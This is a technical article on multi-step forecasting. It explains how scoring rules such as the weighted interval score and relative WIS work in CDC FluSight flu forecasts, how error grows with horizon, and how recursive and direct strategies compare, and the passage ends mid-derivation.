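# Multi-Step Forecasting: How Accuracy Falls With Longer Horizons and Smaller Areas

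## What a multi-step forecast is and how to score it

A multi-step forecast is a set of predictions, made on one date, of the same quantity for several future periods. Central banks forecast inflation quarter by quarter, grid operators forecast electricity demand hour by hour, and health agencies forecast hospital admissions for each of the next few weeks, often for many places at once. Forecasts are usually less accurate for later periods and smaller places, though how much less accurate they appear depends a good deal on how accuracy is measured.

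Suppose a state health department forecasts weekly flu cases for the whole state and for each of its 60 counties, one to four weeks ahead. The forecast origin is the date the department makes the forecast, using only data available by then. The horizon, written h, is the number of time steps from the origin to the predicted week. Here a time step is one week, so h runs from 1 to 4. The area is the state or one county. Each combination of area and future week is one target, so each origin produces 61 × 4 = 244 targets.

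FluSight, the flu forecasting project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), works in much this way. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) describes how 26 teams predicted weekly flu hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead for the nation, the 50 states, Washington D.C. and Puerto Rico. The first horizon can be zero weeks because data arrive late. For example, the forecasts in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) cover the current week and the next two.

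The rule about available data matters most when someone tests a model on past seasons. Hospitals revise their figures, so a test that uses the corrected figures gives the model information that no forecaster had at the time. Mathis and colleagues found that 83% of revisions in 2022–23 changed a state's weekly count by fewer than 10 admissions. That is trivial for a large state, but a change of 9 would matter a lot in a county with 40 cases.

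A forecaster can forecast week four by applying a one-week model four times in a row (the recursive strategy) or by fitting a separate model for that horizon (the direct strategy). The same scoring methods apply to both.

### Scoring a single number

The simplest forecast is one number per target. For N targets with outcomes $y_i$ and forecasts $\hat y_i$, the two most common scores are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

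$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat y_i-y_i| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2$$

Many papers report the square root of the MSE (RMSE), which is in the same units as the data. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the MAE and MSE can rank two models differently. Suppose model A misses by 10 cases in each of four weeks, while model B is exactly right for three weeks and misses by 30 in the fourth. Model B has the lower MAE (7.5 against 10) but the higher MSE (225 against 100). A health department's choice between them should depend on whether one large miss would do more harm than four smaller ones.

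Differences in size between areas cause a bigger problem. A county forecast of 50 cases is off by 10 if the actual count is 40, and a state forecast of 10,500 is off by 500 if the actual count is 10,000. The county forecast is fifty times better by absolute error. As a percentage of the actual count, though, the county forecast is off by 25% and the state forecast by 5%, which makes the state forecast five times better. Both measures are valid. Someone ordering antiviral drugs for the whole state cares about the 500 cases, while the percentages are more useful for judging how well each forecast tracked its own epidemic.

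Percentage error is undefined when the outcome is zero, which is common in small counties. It also rewards low forecasts. If a county will have either 20 or 80 cases, with equal probability, a forecast of 50 is off by 150% or 37.5%, an average of about 94%. A forecast of 20 is off by 0% or 75%, an average of 37.5%. A forecaster who wants a good percentage score should therefore predict 20, even though the mean is 50. Statisticians call a score proper if a forecaster can do no better, on average, than to report what she believes. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) warn in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that dividing by the later outcome can make a score improper.

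### Scoring a range

Most disease forecasts now come as a set of ranges. FluSight teams submit 23 percentiles for each target, which give a median and eleven ranges, from a 10% range to a 98% range.

The obvious check on a forecast range is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the range. An 80% range should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. The 90% ranges from the FluSight ensemble, which combines the teams' submissions, contained 86% of outcomes in 2023–24 and 76% in 2024–25, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*. Coverage isn't enough on its own because it ignores the width of the ranges. A forecaster could achieve 90% coverage without providing any useful information by giving a range of zero to a million in nine weeks out of ten and a range that is sure to miss in the tenth.

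The interval score adds the width. For a range from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α (so α = 0.2 for an 80% range) and an outcome y, it is

$$IS_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The first term is the width of the range. The other terms are penalties for an outcome below or above the range, and they are larger for ranges with higher stated coverage. Each case by which the outcome misses the range adds 4 points for a 50% range and 40 points for a 95% range.

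The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such ranges with the median m. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the version that disease forecasters use:

$$WIS=\frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Lower scores are better, and the score is in the units of the data. The weights α/2 cancel the 2/α in the penalties, so each case by which the observed count falls outside a range adds one point to the sum, while each case of a range's width adds only α/2.

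Take the county forecast again, with a median of 50, a single 80% range from 42 to 60, and an outcome of 40. The width is 18. The outcome lies 2 cases below the range, and the penalty is 10 points per case, so the interval score is 18 + 20 = 38. The WIS is then

$$\frac{1}{1.5}\left(\tfrac12\times 10+0.1\times 38\right)=\frac{5+3.8}{1.5}\approx 5.9$$

A wider range, from 35 to 65, would have contained the outcome and scored 5.3. A range from 0 to 100 would also have contained it and scored 10. A forecast of "50" with no range would have scored 10 as well, because the WIS of a single number equals its absolute error.

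The WIS is proper, but two proper scores can still rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and one with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The forecast centred on 80 has the better (lower) WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because its ranges lie closer to the outcome. The forecast centred on 60 has the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, because its longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. If the count is hospital beds, the WIS seems the better guide, because the 95th percentile of the forecast centred on 80 was 128 beds, closer to the 190 needed than the other forecast's 118.

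### Comparing areas of different size

Because the WIS is in units of cases, it rises and falls with the size of the epidemic. The FluSight ensemble's total WIS was 197,834 in 2023–24 and 554,066 in 2024–25, but we can't tell from these totals alone whether the forecasts got worse or the flu season got bigger. For the same reason, averaging raw scores over a state and its counties mostly reflects the state's score.

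One remedy is to take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before computing the score. Taking the logarithm of the finished WIS instead would make it improper. On the logarithmic scale the county's error is ln(50/40) = 0.22 and the state's is ln(10,500/10,000) = 0.05, close to their percentage errors. Bosse and colleagues also interpret the logarithmic error in a way that suits epidemics. If cases grow exponentially, the error at horizon h equals h times the error in the average growth rate. For example, if a county stays at 1,000 cases for four weeks, a forecaster who expects growth of 0.2 a week (on the logarithmic scale) predicts 2,226 and misses by 1,226 cases, while one who expects an equal decline predicts 449 and misses by 551. Both were equally wrong about growth and have a logarithmic error of 0.8, but the first forecaster's error in cases is more than twice the second's.

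Since zero has no logarithm, forecasters usually add 1 to every count. This works well for counts in the hundreds but badly for counts near zero, where forecasting 1 case when none occur gives the same error, 0.69, as forecasting 20,000 cases for a state when 10,000 occur. Adding a larger number reduces the influence of small counties, but it also makes the score behave more like one based on raw counts. Adding a smaller number increases the influence of small places, and when Bosse and colleagues added only 0.001 to European COVID-19 data, the smallest countries received the most weight. Logarithmic scoring is also designed to measure relative error rather than the burden of disease, so 500 unexpected patients add little to the error if they are 5% of the total.

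Scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale instead of on raw counts can change whether a model beats a reference forecast. In 2022–23, a FluSight model from Johns Hopkins University, JHU_IDD-CovidSP, had 88% more error than a simple reference forecast on raw counts and 18% less on the logarithmic scale. This would be expected if its worst errors came where counts were high. But the same five models led on both scales that season, so the choice of scale doesn't always affect which models score best.

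The "simple reference forecast" in that comparison is a baseline, and the other common remedy is to divide a model's score by the baseline's. The FluSight baseline repeats last week's value as its median for all four horizons and builds its ranges from past week-to-week changes. Relative WIS is the ratio of a model's WIS to the baseline's on the same targets, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports a relative WIS of 0.61 for the ensemble of US COVID-19 death forecasts, or 39% less error than the baseline.

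When some teams skip some weeks, the calculation takes a few more steps. For each pair of models i and m, the evaluator takes the targets that both forecast and divides the average WIS of i by that of m, which gives a ratio $\theta_{i,m}$. The geometric mean of these ratios over all M models is the overall skill of model i, and dividing it by the baseline's skill gives the relative WIS:

$$\theta_i=\Big(\prod_{m=1}^{M}\theta_{i,m}\Big)^{1/M} \qquad\qquad \text{relative WIS}_i=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}$$

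This keeps a team from gaining an advantage by forecasting mostly in quiet weeks. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* notes that WIS tends to be low in those weeks.

A model's score relative to a baseline can improve at longer horizons even as its forecasts get worse, if the baseline worsens faster. In the COVID-19 death forecasts, the baseline was a forecast of no change, and its average WIS rose from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four weeks. The best average WIS among the models worsened from 24.9 to 39.9, but fell from 70% to 57% of the baseline's. Eleven models beat the baseline at one week and nineteen at four. Someone who saw only the relative scores might wrongly conclude that deaths were easier to predict four weeks ahead than one.

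### Three questions and the comparison each one needs

An evaluator can use raw WIS or MAE to test whether later weeks are harder to forecast than earlier ones, because the area stays the same and only the horizon changes. The forecasts compared must be for the same target weeks. Otherwise, the four-week forecasts may score worse because they cover a harder part of the season. Bracher and colleagues advise reporting each horizon separately, since long horizons tend to have larger and more variable scores and can dominate an average.

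Raw scores can't show whether a county is harder to forecast than its state, because the outcomes differ in size. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, put US hospital forecasts on the logarithmic scale and found that error still generally rose as a state's population fell. Relative WIS instead measures how much a model improves on a "same as last week" forecast in each place. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, used it to compare states with counties. They grouped the counties by population because forecasts for places with almost no cases could look misleadingly accurate.

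A local model and a state forecast can be compared by scoring both against the same county's outcome. Because the outcome is the same for both, its size doesn't distort the comparison, and almost any proper score is fair. Kim, Pasco and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States*, using 173 health service areas, which are groups of counties that share hospitals. They forecast the percentage of emergency visits due to flu, so the state forecast could be applied to each area without rescaling. The local forecast had the lower average WIS in 98.8% of areas at one week and in 69.4% at four weeks. All of these areas had more than 250,000 people, so the result may not hold for small counties.

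A county can be harder to predict than its state even when a local model is the best available way to predict it. The title of that paper therefore doesn't conflict with the findings of White and León, though it could easily be misread as claiming that local areas are easier to forecast than states.

### Being right about many targets at once

All of these scores are calculated for one target at a time and then averaged. A health department that has to staff ten hospitals may need all ten forecasts to be accurate at the same time, which is a much stricter requirement.

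If ten 90% ranges are independent of each other, the chance that all ten contain their outcomes is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. For the 244 targets of the running case it would be roughly 7 in a trillion. Real targets are not independent, and then the individual ranges settle very little. If the ten ranges always succeed or fail together, all of them hold 90% of the time. If the misses take turns, so that exactly one range fails every week, each still has 90% coverage and all ten never hold at once. In general, for n ranges that each hold with probability p,

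$$\max\big(0,\;1-n(1-p)\big)\;\le\;P(\text{all hold})\;\le\;p$$

In all these cases, nine of the ten ranges contain the actual value on average, so average coverage can't be used to distinguish the cases. Adding a target can never raise the chance that every range contains its actual value.

Flu forecasts for different places tend to fail together, because one wave hits many places in the same few weeks. Over the 2022–23 season, the FluSight ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% ranges contained 86% of outcomes, but in the worst week, during the steep rise of November 2022, they contained only 29%, or about 15 of 52 jurisdictions. If misses were independent, so many would almost never fall in the same week. Because misses cluster, the chance that ten 90% ranges all contain their outcomes is probably higher than the 35% expected under independence, but in occasional weeks nearly all the ranges miss.

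A forecaster who doesn't know how the misses are related can still guarantee how often all the ranges hold together by widening them. If ten 99% ranges each have their stated coverage, all ten hold at least 90% of the time. The alternative is to forecast whole paths, for instance as a set of simulated epidemics across all weeks and counties, and score each path as a unit. Bracher and colleagues mention this approach for forecasts at several horizons. The 23 percentiles that FluSight collects for each target don't allow this because they don't show which misses occur together. For the same reason, they can't give the probability that total admissions over the next four weeks will exceed a hospital's capacity.

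## How much error to expect at each horizon

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how flu admissions behave would usually make larger errors four weeks ahead than one week ahead, because more can happen in four weeks. Real forecasters also have to estimate that behaviour from limited data, and may not know the current number of admissions precisely. New shocks, wrong parameters and a wrong starting point all add error at longer horizons, but at very different rates.

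### New shocks

The simplest model in which today's value helps to predict tomorrow's is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

$$y_{t+1}=\varphi y_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here y is the series' distance from its long-run mean, φ is the fraction of that distance that remains after one step, and ε is an unpredictable shock with mean zero and variance s². If a hospital averages 100 flu patients, has 110 now, and φ is 0.9, the best forecast is 109 for next week and 108.1 for the week after. Applying the equation h times gives

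$$y_{t+h}=\varphi^h y_t+\varepsilon_{t+h}+\varphi\,\varepsilon_{t+h-1}+\dots+\varphi^{h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The forecaster knows the first term, which is her best forecast. The rest is her error. If the shocks are independent, their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(e_h)=s^2\left(1+\varphi^2+\dots+\varphi^{2(h-1)}\right)=s^2\,\frac{1-\varphi^{2h}}{1-\varphi^2}$$

With φ = 0.9 and s = 1, the error variance is 1.00 at step 1, 3.00 at step 4 and 4.84 at step 12. It can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes is the variance of the series itself. Each extra step adds a new shock, but the effect of older shocks fades, and at long horizons the best forecast is the mean.

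If φ is 1, shocks never fade and the series is a random walk. Every term in the sum is then 1, so the error variance is s²h, which gives 1, 4 and 12 at the same three steps and grows without limit. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it doubles when the horizon quadruples. The no-change baseline for US COVID-19 deaths came very close to this, with an average WIS that almost doubled between one week and four.

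Many series lie between these two cases. Exponential smoothing, a common method that averages the latest observation with the previous forecast, is the best method for a series in which part of each surprise is permanent and the rest is temporary. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) gives the method's error variance at step h as 1 + (h − 1)w² times the one-step variance, where w is the weight on the latest observation. With w = 0.3, the variance has only doubled by step 12, but it keeps growing without limit.

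These variances are irreducible error, so a different strategy can't lower them. *FreDo* (2022) makes this point about models that predict every future step at once. Such models never feed a forecast back into themselves, but their lowest possible squared error on an autoregression still rises at every step.

The same reasoning applies well beyond the AR(1). A forecaster who predicts four weeks ahead can update that forecast each week until then. *Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (2024) writes the h-step error as the sum of these updates. If the forecasts are the best possible, the updates are uncorrelated and their variances add, so an earlier forecast of the same week can't be more accurate on average than a later one. Forecasts of US GDP growth from the Federal Reserve's staff and a survey of professional forecasters fit this pattern. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability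 Under Measurement Error* (2021) compares forecasts of the same quarter at different horizons within each source, and the shorter horizon did better every time.

Error can appear to fall at longer horizons. Catt (2026) points out in *On the Limits of Prediction* that predictive information can be concentrated at seasonal horizons. For example, last month's ice cream sales alone may be a better guide to sales in twelve months than in six. But this depends on the forecaster using only part of the history. If she uses all of it, and the series behaves the same way throughout, she has all the information she had at any earlier date, plus newer data. Some target periods are also harder to forecast than others. Chatfield notes that forecast ranges from multiplicative Holt-Winters, a seasonal method, tend to be wider near a seasonal peak, so a shop in October might be less sure about December than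 about February.

### Wrong parameters

Suppose the forecaster estimates φ as 0.95 when its true value is 0.9. Her forecast of the distance from the mean after h steps is 0.95^h times the current distance, when it should be 0.9^h times. The gap between the two multipliers is 0.05 at step 1 and 0.16 at step 4. It peaks near 0.26 at steps 13 and 14, then falls to 0.07 by step 50. The gap grows at first because each step repeats the mistake, then shrinks because both forecasts are returning to the same mean.

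A mistake of this size is ordinary, since the standard error of an estimate of φ from 50 observations is about 0.06 when the true value is 0.9. Chatfield suggests that parameter uncertainty can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters at long horizons.

The table gives the expected squared error of several forecasts, again with s = 1. The first four columns of errors are for the autoregression with φ = 0.9, and the last is for a random walk.

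| Step | Best forecast | Forecast using 0.95 | Repeat the last value | Long-run mean | Random walk, best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 5.26 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 3.62 | 5.26 | 4 |
| 12 | 4.84 | 5.19 | 7.55 | 5.26 | 12 |
| 24 | 5.23 | 5.47 | 9.69 | 5.26 | 24 |
| 50 | 5.26 | 5.29 | 10.47 | 5.26 | 50 |

Using the wrong parameter never raises the squared error by more than about 7%, because new shocks account for nearly all of the error. But from step 13 onward, the forecaster would do better to predict the mean, because the current value then contains so little information that a modest mistake in using it outweighs the benefit. Her forecasts are at most about 4% worse than predicting the mean, but she could miss this loss if she checked only whether her model was close to the best possible one.

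Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, give a general way to calculate how repetition changes estimation error. They differentiate the h-step model's parameters with respect to the one-step model's. For the AR(1), the derivative of φ^h is hφ^(h−1), so a small error in φ grows by that factor. With φ = 0.9, the factor reaches 3.9 at steps 9 and 10 and drops below 1 from step 35 onward. (The 0.95 example peaks a little later because 0.05 isn't a very small error.)

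When φ is closer to 1, an error in the estimate affects the forecast for longer. An estimate of 0.99 when the truth is 0.98 produces a gap of 0.01 at step 1, which reaches 0.25 at step 69. If the estimate is above 1, the gap keeps growing. With a truth of 0.98 and an estimate of 1.03, the gap is again 0.05 at step 1, then 0.64 by step 12 and 4.0 by step 50. For a series now 10 units above its mean, the 50-step forecast would be 44 units above the mean, when it should be less than 4.

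A mistaken trend adds error in yet another way. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a steady drift, and estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes. If one year's shock has variance K², the estimated drift has variance K²/m. A forecaster who projects the drift τ years ahead multiplies her mistake by τ, so the expected squared error is

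$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. With five years of data (m = 5), the two terms are equal at a five-year horizon, but at twenty years the drift error contributes 80 of the total of 100. Sixteen years of data would reduce that total to 45.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, by forecasting from each past date using only earlier data. With m = 5, this gave 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts but were about twice as large, probably because yearly changes were positively correlated, so one unusually good year tended to follow another. Allowing for this correlation gave a good fit. Using more past data reduced the errors roughly as expected.

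### When does recursive error compound exponentially?

Many papers warn that errors compound exponentially in a recursive forecast, which feeds its own output back in as input. Moreira (2026) claims in *The Granularity Paradox* that, for an AR(1), "even a minor parameter bias" leads to exponential divergence over 365 daily steps. This is not true as a general rule, since in the example of 0.95 and 0.9 the gap after 365 steps is less than one hundred-millionth. The warning is right for an estimate of 1.03, which multiplies the starting value by about 48,000 over that horizon.

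The mathematical bounds behind the claim contain the same condition. Suppose each step adds a new error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L. If the starting point is exact, the error after n steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}$$

*LeapTS* (2026) uses this bound to argue against recursion, and assumes that the multiplier L is above 1. With L = 1.1, the bound after 50 steps is 1,164 times the one-step error. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds ten times that error. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) covers both cases and also L = 1, where the error grows in proportion to n if all the mistakes point the same way, and to √n if they are independent. These are worst cases, so even a multiplier above 1 doesn't guarantee that a particular forecast's error will grow exponentially.

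Some recursive models have a much better guarantee. For a model of sparse disease counts, *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) proves that the gap between the predicted and true probability distributions grows no faster than the square root of the horizon. Forecasts also have irreducible error, which this bound does not include.

A multi-step forecast can also go badly wrong when the model never takes its own forecasts as input. Yang (2026), in *Leaky-integrator reconstruction*, trained eight neural forecasters and a linear autoregression to predict the next change in each of 20 series, then added up the predicted changes over 336 steps. Seven of the neural forecasters had average errors between 1.6 and 3.8 standard deviations of the training data, compared with 0.8 for the linear model. Yang then removed the feedback from three of the networks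 by giving them the true past at every step. Their average error was 2.3, versus 1.8 when they ran recursively.

So these large errors came from biases in the networks' predicted changes, which added up over the steps, and not from feedback. A constant bias of b per step adds bh to the error at horizon h. This contribution grows linearly and can be very large after 336 steps. Yang shrank the accumulated change by 10% at every step, which reduced the seven networks' average errors by 43% to 75%. The drawback is that this also shrinks any real trend in the series.

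Forecast error can grow exponentially when the series itself does. During the rise of a flu season, cases might increase by 20% a week, a weekly multiplier of 1.2. A forecaster who estimates 1.25 will be too high by 5% of the starting case count after one week and by 37% after four. This growth can't last long, because there are eventually too few people left to infect, but a four-week forecast may fall entirely within the rise.

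### A wrong starting point

In a chaotic system, a forecaster can have exactly the right equation, with no new shocks at all, and still lose all accuracy. The standard example is the logistic map:

$$x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t)$$

In the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x), where x stays between 0 and 1, each step multiplies a small error by the absolute slope of the curve, |4 − 8x|. This multiplier is close to zero when x is near 0.5 and close to 4 when x is near 0 or 1. Starting from x = 0.3, the first five multipliers are 1.6, 2.7, 0.3, 4.0 and 3.8, which together enlarge the error about 20 times. Over a long run the geometric mean of the multipliers is 2, so an error typically doubles at each step. An initial error of one in a million therefore grows to about the full range of x after about 20 steps, since 2^20 is about a million.

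Reducing the initial measurement error by a factor of 1,000, to one part in a billion, extends the forecast by only ten steps.

Once the error has reached full size, a single run of the correct equation is less accurate than always predicting the mean of 0.5. The forecast is then effectively an unrelated value from the same series, with an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.125 for the mean. Averaging many runs from slightly different starting points avoids this, because the average moves towards the mean as the runs spread out.

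Velichko, N'Gbo and colleagues (2026), in *FEG-Pro*, recovered the doubling rate from data alone. They took 20,000 values of the logistic map and made a forecast at each horizon from what had followed the three most similar past stretches. They plotted the logarithm of the typical error against the horizon and measured a slope of 0.6916. If the error doubled at every step, the slope would be ln 2 = 0.6931. Their forecasts were direct, with no feedback, so the exponential growth came from the system and would have appeared under either strategy.

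Their estimates were much less accurate under harder conditions. When they cut the record into pieces of 625 values, the average slope rose to 0.84. For a map whose errors grow tenfold per step, they measured a slope of 1.37 when the true value was 2.30, probably because the error reached its maximum within a few steps and left almost no growth to measure. Few hospitals have 625 weeks of comparable flu data, let alone 20,000, so a growth rate estimated this way from weekly admissions would be very uncertain.

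### Plotting error against horizon

A forecaster rarely knows in advance which of these patterns applies, but she can check by replaying the past:

1. Choose a past origin and fit the model using only the data available then.
2. Forecast steps 1 to H and record the error at each step.
3. Move the origin forward one step and repeat, as far as the data allow.
4. For each horizon, average the squared errors over the same target periods, and plot the averages against h.
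5. Do the same for at least one baseline and draw it on the same plot.

Statisticians call this time-series cross-validation. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on Time-Series Cross-Validation* (2016) recommends it when there is too little history to set aside a separate test period, and the tsCV function, described in R Documentation's *Time series cross-validation*, computes the errors. In the lecture slides *Forecasting II*, a simple trend model does very well at the fifth step from a December 2015 origin, but one origin isn't enough to show how well the model usually does at that horizon.

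If the curve **levels off**, the series probably returns to a mean, and the useful baseline is that mean. *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series* measures a forecast's content as the percentage by which its squared error is lower than that of forecasting the mean. For the autoregression with φ = 0.9, this is 81% at step 1, 43% at step 4 and 8% at step 12. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) found that, on average across countries, average forecasts of GDP growth were informative only up to two quarters ahead. Weather forecasters generally don't publish forecasts beyond the point where they stop improving on the long-run average, as *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* observes, but economists have no comparable custom.

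In *Implementing Time Series Cross Validation to Evaluate the Forecasting Model Performance*, three of five models had roughly the same percentage error from one to seven steps ahead. If a model's error is equally flat from the first step and close to the error from always forecasting the mean, the model has found almost nothing to predict. If its error is flat but well below that level, the model is probably relying on a pattern such as a weekly cycle, which is as easy to predict a week ahead as a day ahead.

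If the squared error grows in a straight line as the horizon lengthens, the series resembles a random walk. Its past average is a poor guide to its future, and repeating the last value is a better baseline. If the series does return to a mean, repeating the last value eventually has twice the squared error of predicting the mean, as in the table above, so comparing a model with that baseline at long horizons makes the model look better than it is.

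A mistaken trend and exponential error growth can both bend the curve upward, but plotting the logarithm of the typical error helps to tell them apart. If errors grow by a constant percentage per step, the logarithm rises in a straight line against the horizon h. If they grow as a power of h, it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of h, with a slope of about ½ for accumulated shocks and 1 for a mistaken trend or constant bias. Yang found slopes of 0.41 to 0.45 for models trained to predict changes over many steps at once, close to the 0.41 of a random-walk forecast on the same data. In a chaotic system, the logarithm of the error first rises in a straight line against h and then flattens.

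These shapes are hard to tell apart over a few steps. The autoregression's squared error is 1.00, 1.81, 2.47 and 3.00 over the first four steps, and the random walk's is 1, 2, 3 and 4. A 30-week flu season has only about seven four-week periods that don't overlap, and forecasts made in successive weeks share most of their shocks, so the averages at step 4 are much less certain than they would be with the same number of independent forecasts. Farmer and Lafond, who also had overlapping forecasts, simulated many datasets from their model, forecast each one in the same way as the real data, and checked whether the real curve fell within the spread of the simulated ones.

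## How recursive and direct forecasts work, and where each goes wrong

A forecaster predicting flu admissions for each of the next three weeks can build one model and apply it three times, or build three models and apply each once. The choice affects how much error comes from estimating parameters and how much comes from using a model of the wrong form, but it doesn't change the irreducible error.

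The recursive strategy has three steps:

1. Fit one model, m, that predicts next week from the last few weeks, choosing the parameters with the smallest squared one-week errors on past data.
2. Apply m to the latest observations to forecast week one.
3. Treat that forecast as if it were an observation, drop the oldest input, and apply m again to forecast week two. Do the same for week three.

If T is the latest week and the model uses two weeks of input, the three forecasts are

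$$\hat y_{T+1}=m(y_T,\,y_{T-1})\qquad \hat y_{T+2}=m(\hat y_{T+1},\,y_T)\qquad \hat y_{T+3}=m(\hat y_{T+2},\,\hat y_{T+1})$$

By the third step, both inputs are forecasts. In the direct strategy, the forecaster pairs each past stretch of data with the value one week later and fits a first model, then pairs the same stretches with the values two and three weeks later and fits a second and a third. She applies all three to the latest observations:

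$$\hat y_{T+1}=m_1(y_T,\,y_{T-1})\qquad \hat y_{T+2}=m_2(y_T,\,y_{T-1})\qquad \hat y_{T+3}=m_3(y_T,\,y_{T-1})$$

For example, suppose a hospital's admissions, measured as the distance from their mean, follow

$$y_{t+1}=0.3\,y_t+0.5\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Admissions are 20 above the mean this week and were 10 above it last week. The recursive forecast for week one is 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 11. For week two it is 0.3 × 11 + 0.5 × 20 = 13.3, and for week three 0.3 × 13.3 + 0.5 × 11 = 9.5. Substituting the equation into itself gives the coefficients for the direct forecasts. The coefficients on this week and last week are 0.59 and 0.15 at two weeks, and 0.327 and 0.295 at three weeks, so the direct forecasts are also 13.3 and 9.5.

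The forecasts agree because both use the true coefficients. McElroy (2015) proves in *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?* that the two strategies give the same forecasts for a broad class of linear models when both use the same parameters and an unlimited past. In one example, the two sets of forecast weights were almost the same even with three or four observations. Differences in accuracy therefore come mainly from how the forecaster fits the parameters. If she has 30 weeks of data, the recursive model above needs two coefficients, fitted to 28 examples. The direct models need six coefficients in total, and the three-week model has only 26 examples.

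### When the model leaves something out

Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know that last week matters, and predicts from this week alone. With plenty of data, her least-squares coefficient for predicting one week ahead equals ρ₁, the correlation between neighbouring weeks. Multiplying the true equation by $y_t$ and averaging gives ρ₁ = 0.3 + 0.5ρ₁, so ρ₁ = 0.6. The correlation between values two weeks apart is ρ₂ = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.68.

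Her recursive forecast for week two multiplies this week's value by 0.6 twice, or 0.36. Her direct forecast uses 0.68. For any multiplier c, the squared error as a share of the series' variance is

$$1-2c\rho_2+c^2$$

which is 0.64 for the recursive forecast and 0.54 for the direct one. Squaring 0.6 would be correct if this week affected the week after next only by way of next week. Here it also has an effect of its own, with a coefficient of 0.5, and the recursive forecast misses most of it.

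Adding the second lag removes the gap. Both strategies then arrive at 0.59 and 0.15 and have an error of 0.52. The direct forecast with one lag was already close, with an error of 0.54 at two weeks. Its error was higher at one week (0.64) because the forecaster ignores part of the history.

She could have noticed the problem from the one-week errors of her one-lag model. Their correlation with the errors two weeks earlier is 0.41, which should stand out in a hundred weeks of data.

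Noisy measurements cause similar errors and are harder to correct for. Suppose true admissions lose 10% of their distance from the mean each week, and reporting errors make up 20% of the variance of the reported counts. Reports h weeks apart then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9^h. The factor of 0.8 accounts for the noise in today's report and should be applied only once, however far ahead the forecast is. A one-lag recursive model applies it at every step, because its one-week coefficient is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. At four weeks, the model multiplies the latest report's distance from the mean by 0.27, when the best multiplier is 0.52, and its squared error is 9% larger than the direct forecast's. Adding more lags helps average out the noise, but no finite number makes the model exact.

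Recursive forecasts can also shrink today's distance from the mean too little. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, give an example in which an unmeasured quantity keeps pushing the measured one up or down. Both have a multiplier of 0.9 per step, but a one-step regression on the measured quantity alone gives 0.99. At twenty steps, the recursive forecast still keeps 80% of today's distance from the mean, although keeping 37% would be most accurate. Its squared error is then 5% larger than the error from always predicting the mean, while the direct forecast's is 14% smaller.

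With unlimited data, a direct linear forecast can never do worse than a recursive one that uses the same inputs. The proof is short. The direct strategy can choose any coefficients at each horizon, so it finds the best ones. Recursion allows only the coefficients that some one-step model produces when applied repeatedly. And the usual way of fitting it doesn't even search among those for the best long-range forecast, because it looks only at one-step errors. (A compromise is to fit the recursive model to its errors over several steps, which Somalwar and colleagues place between the other two.)

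The loss from a wrong model is sometimes tiny, though. McElroy calculated how well two slightly wrong models would forecast a family of series, given unlimited data. Fitting the models to two-step errors instead of one-step errors improved two-step forecasts only minutely. For monthly seasonal series forecast a year ahead, the gains were larger but usually not dramatic.

### When the model is right

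If the one-lag model is correct, the recursive strategy has the advantage because it estimates the two-step coefficient more precisely. For an AR(1) with coefficient φ and shock variance s², the least-squares estimate of φ has variance (1 − φ²)/T in large samples, where T is now the number of observations.

The recursive two-step coefficient is the square of that estimate. A small error d in the estimate changes the square by about 2φd, so the variance is multiplied by 4φ²:

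$$\text{Var}_{\text{recursive}}\approx\frac{4\varphi^2(1-\varphi^2)}{T}$$

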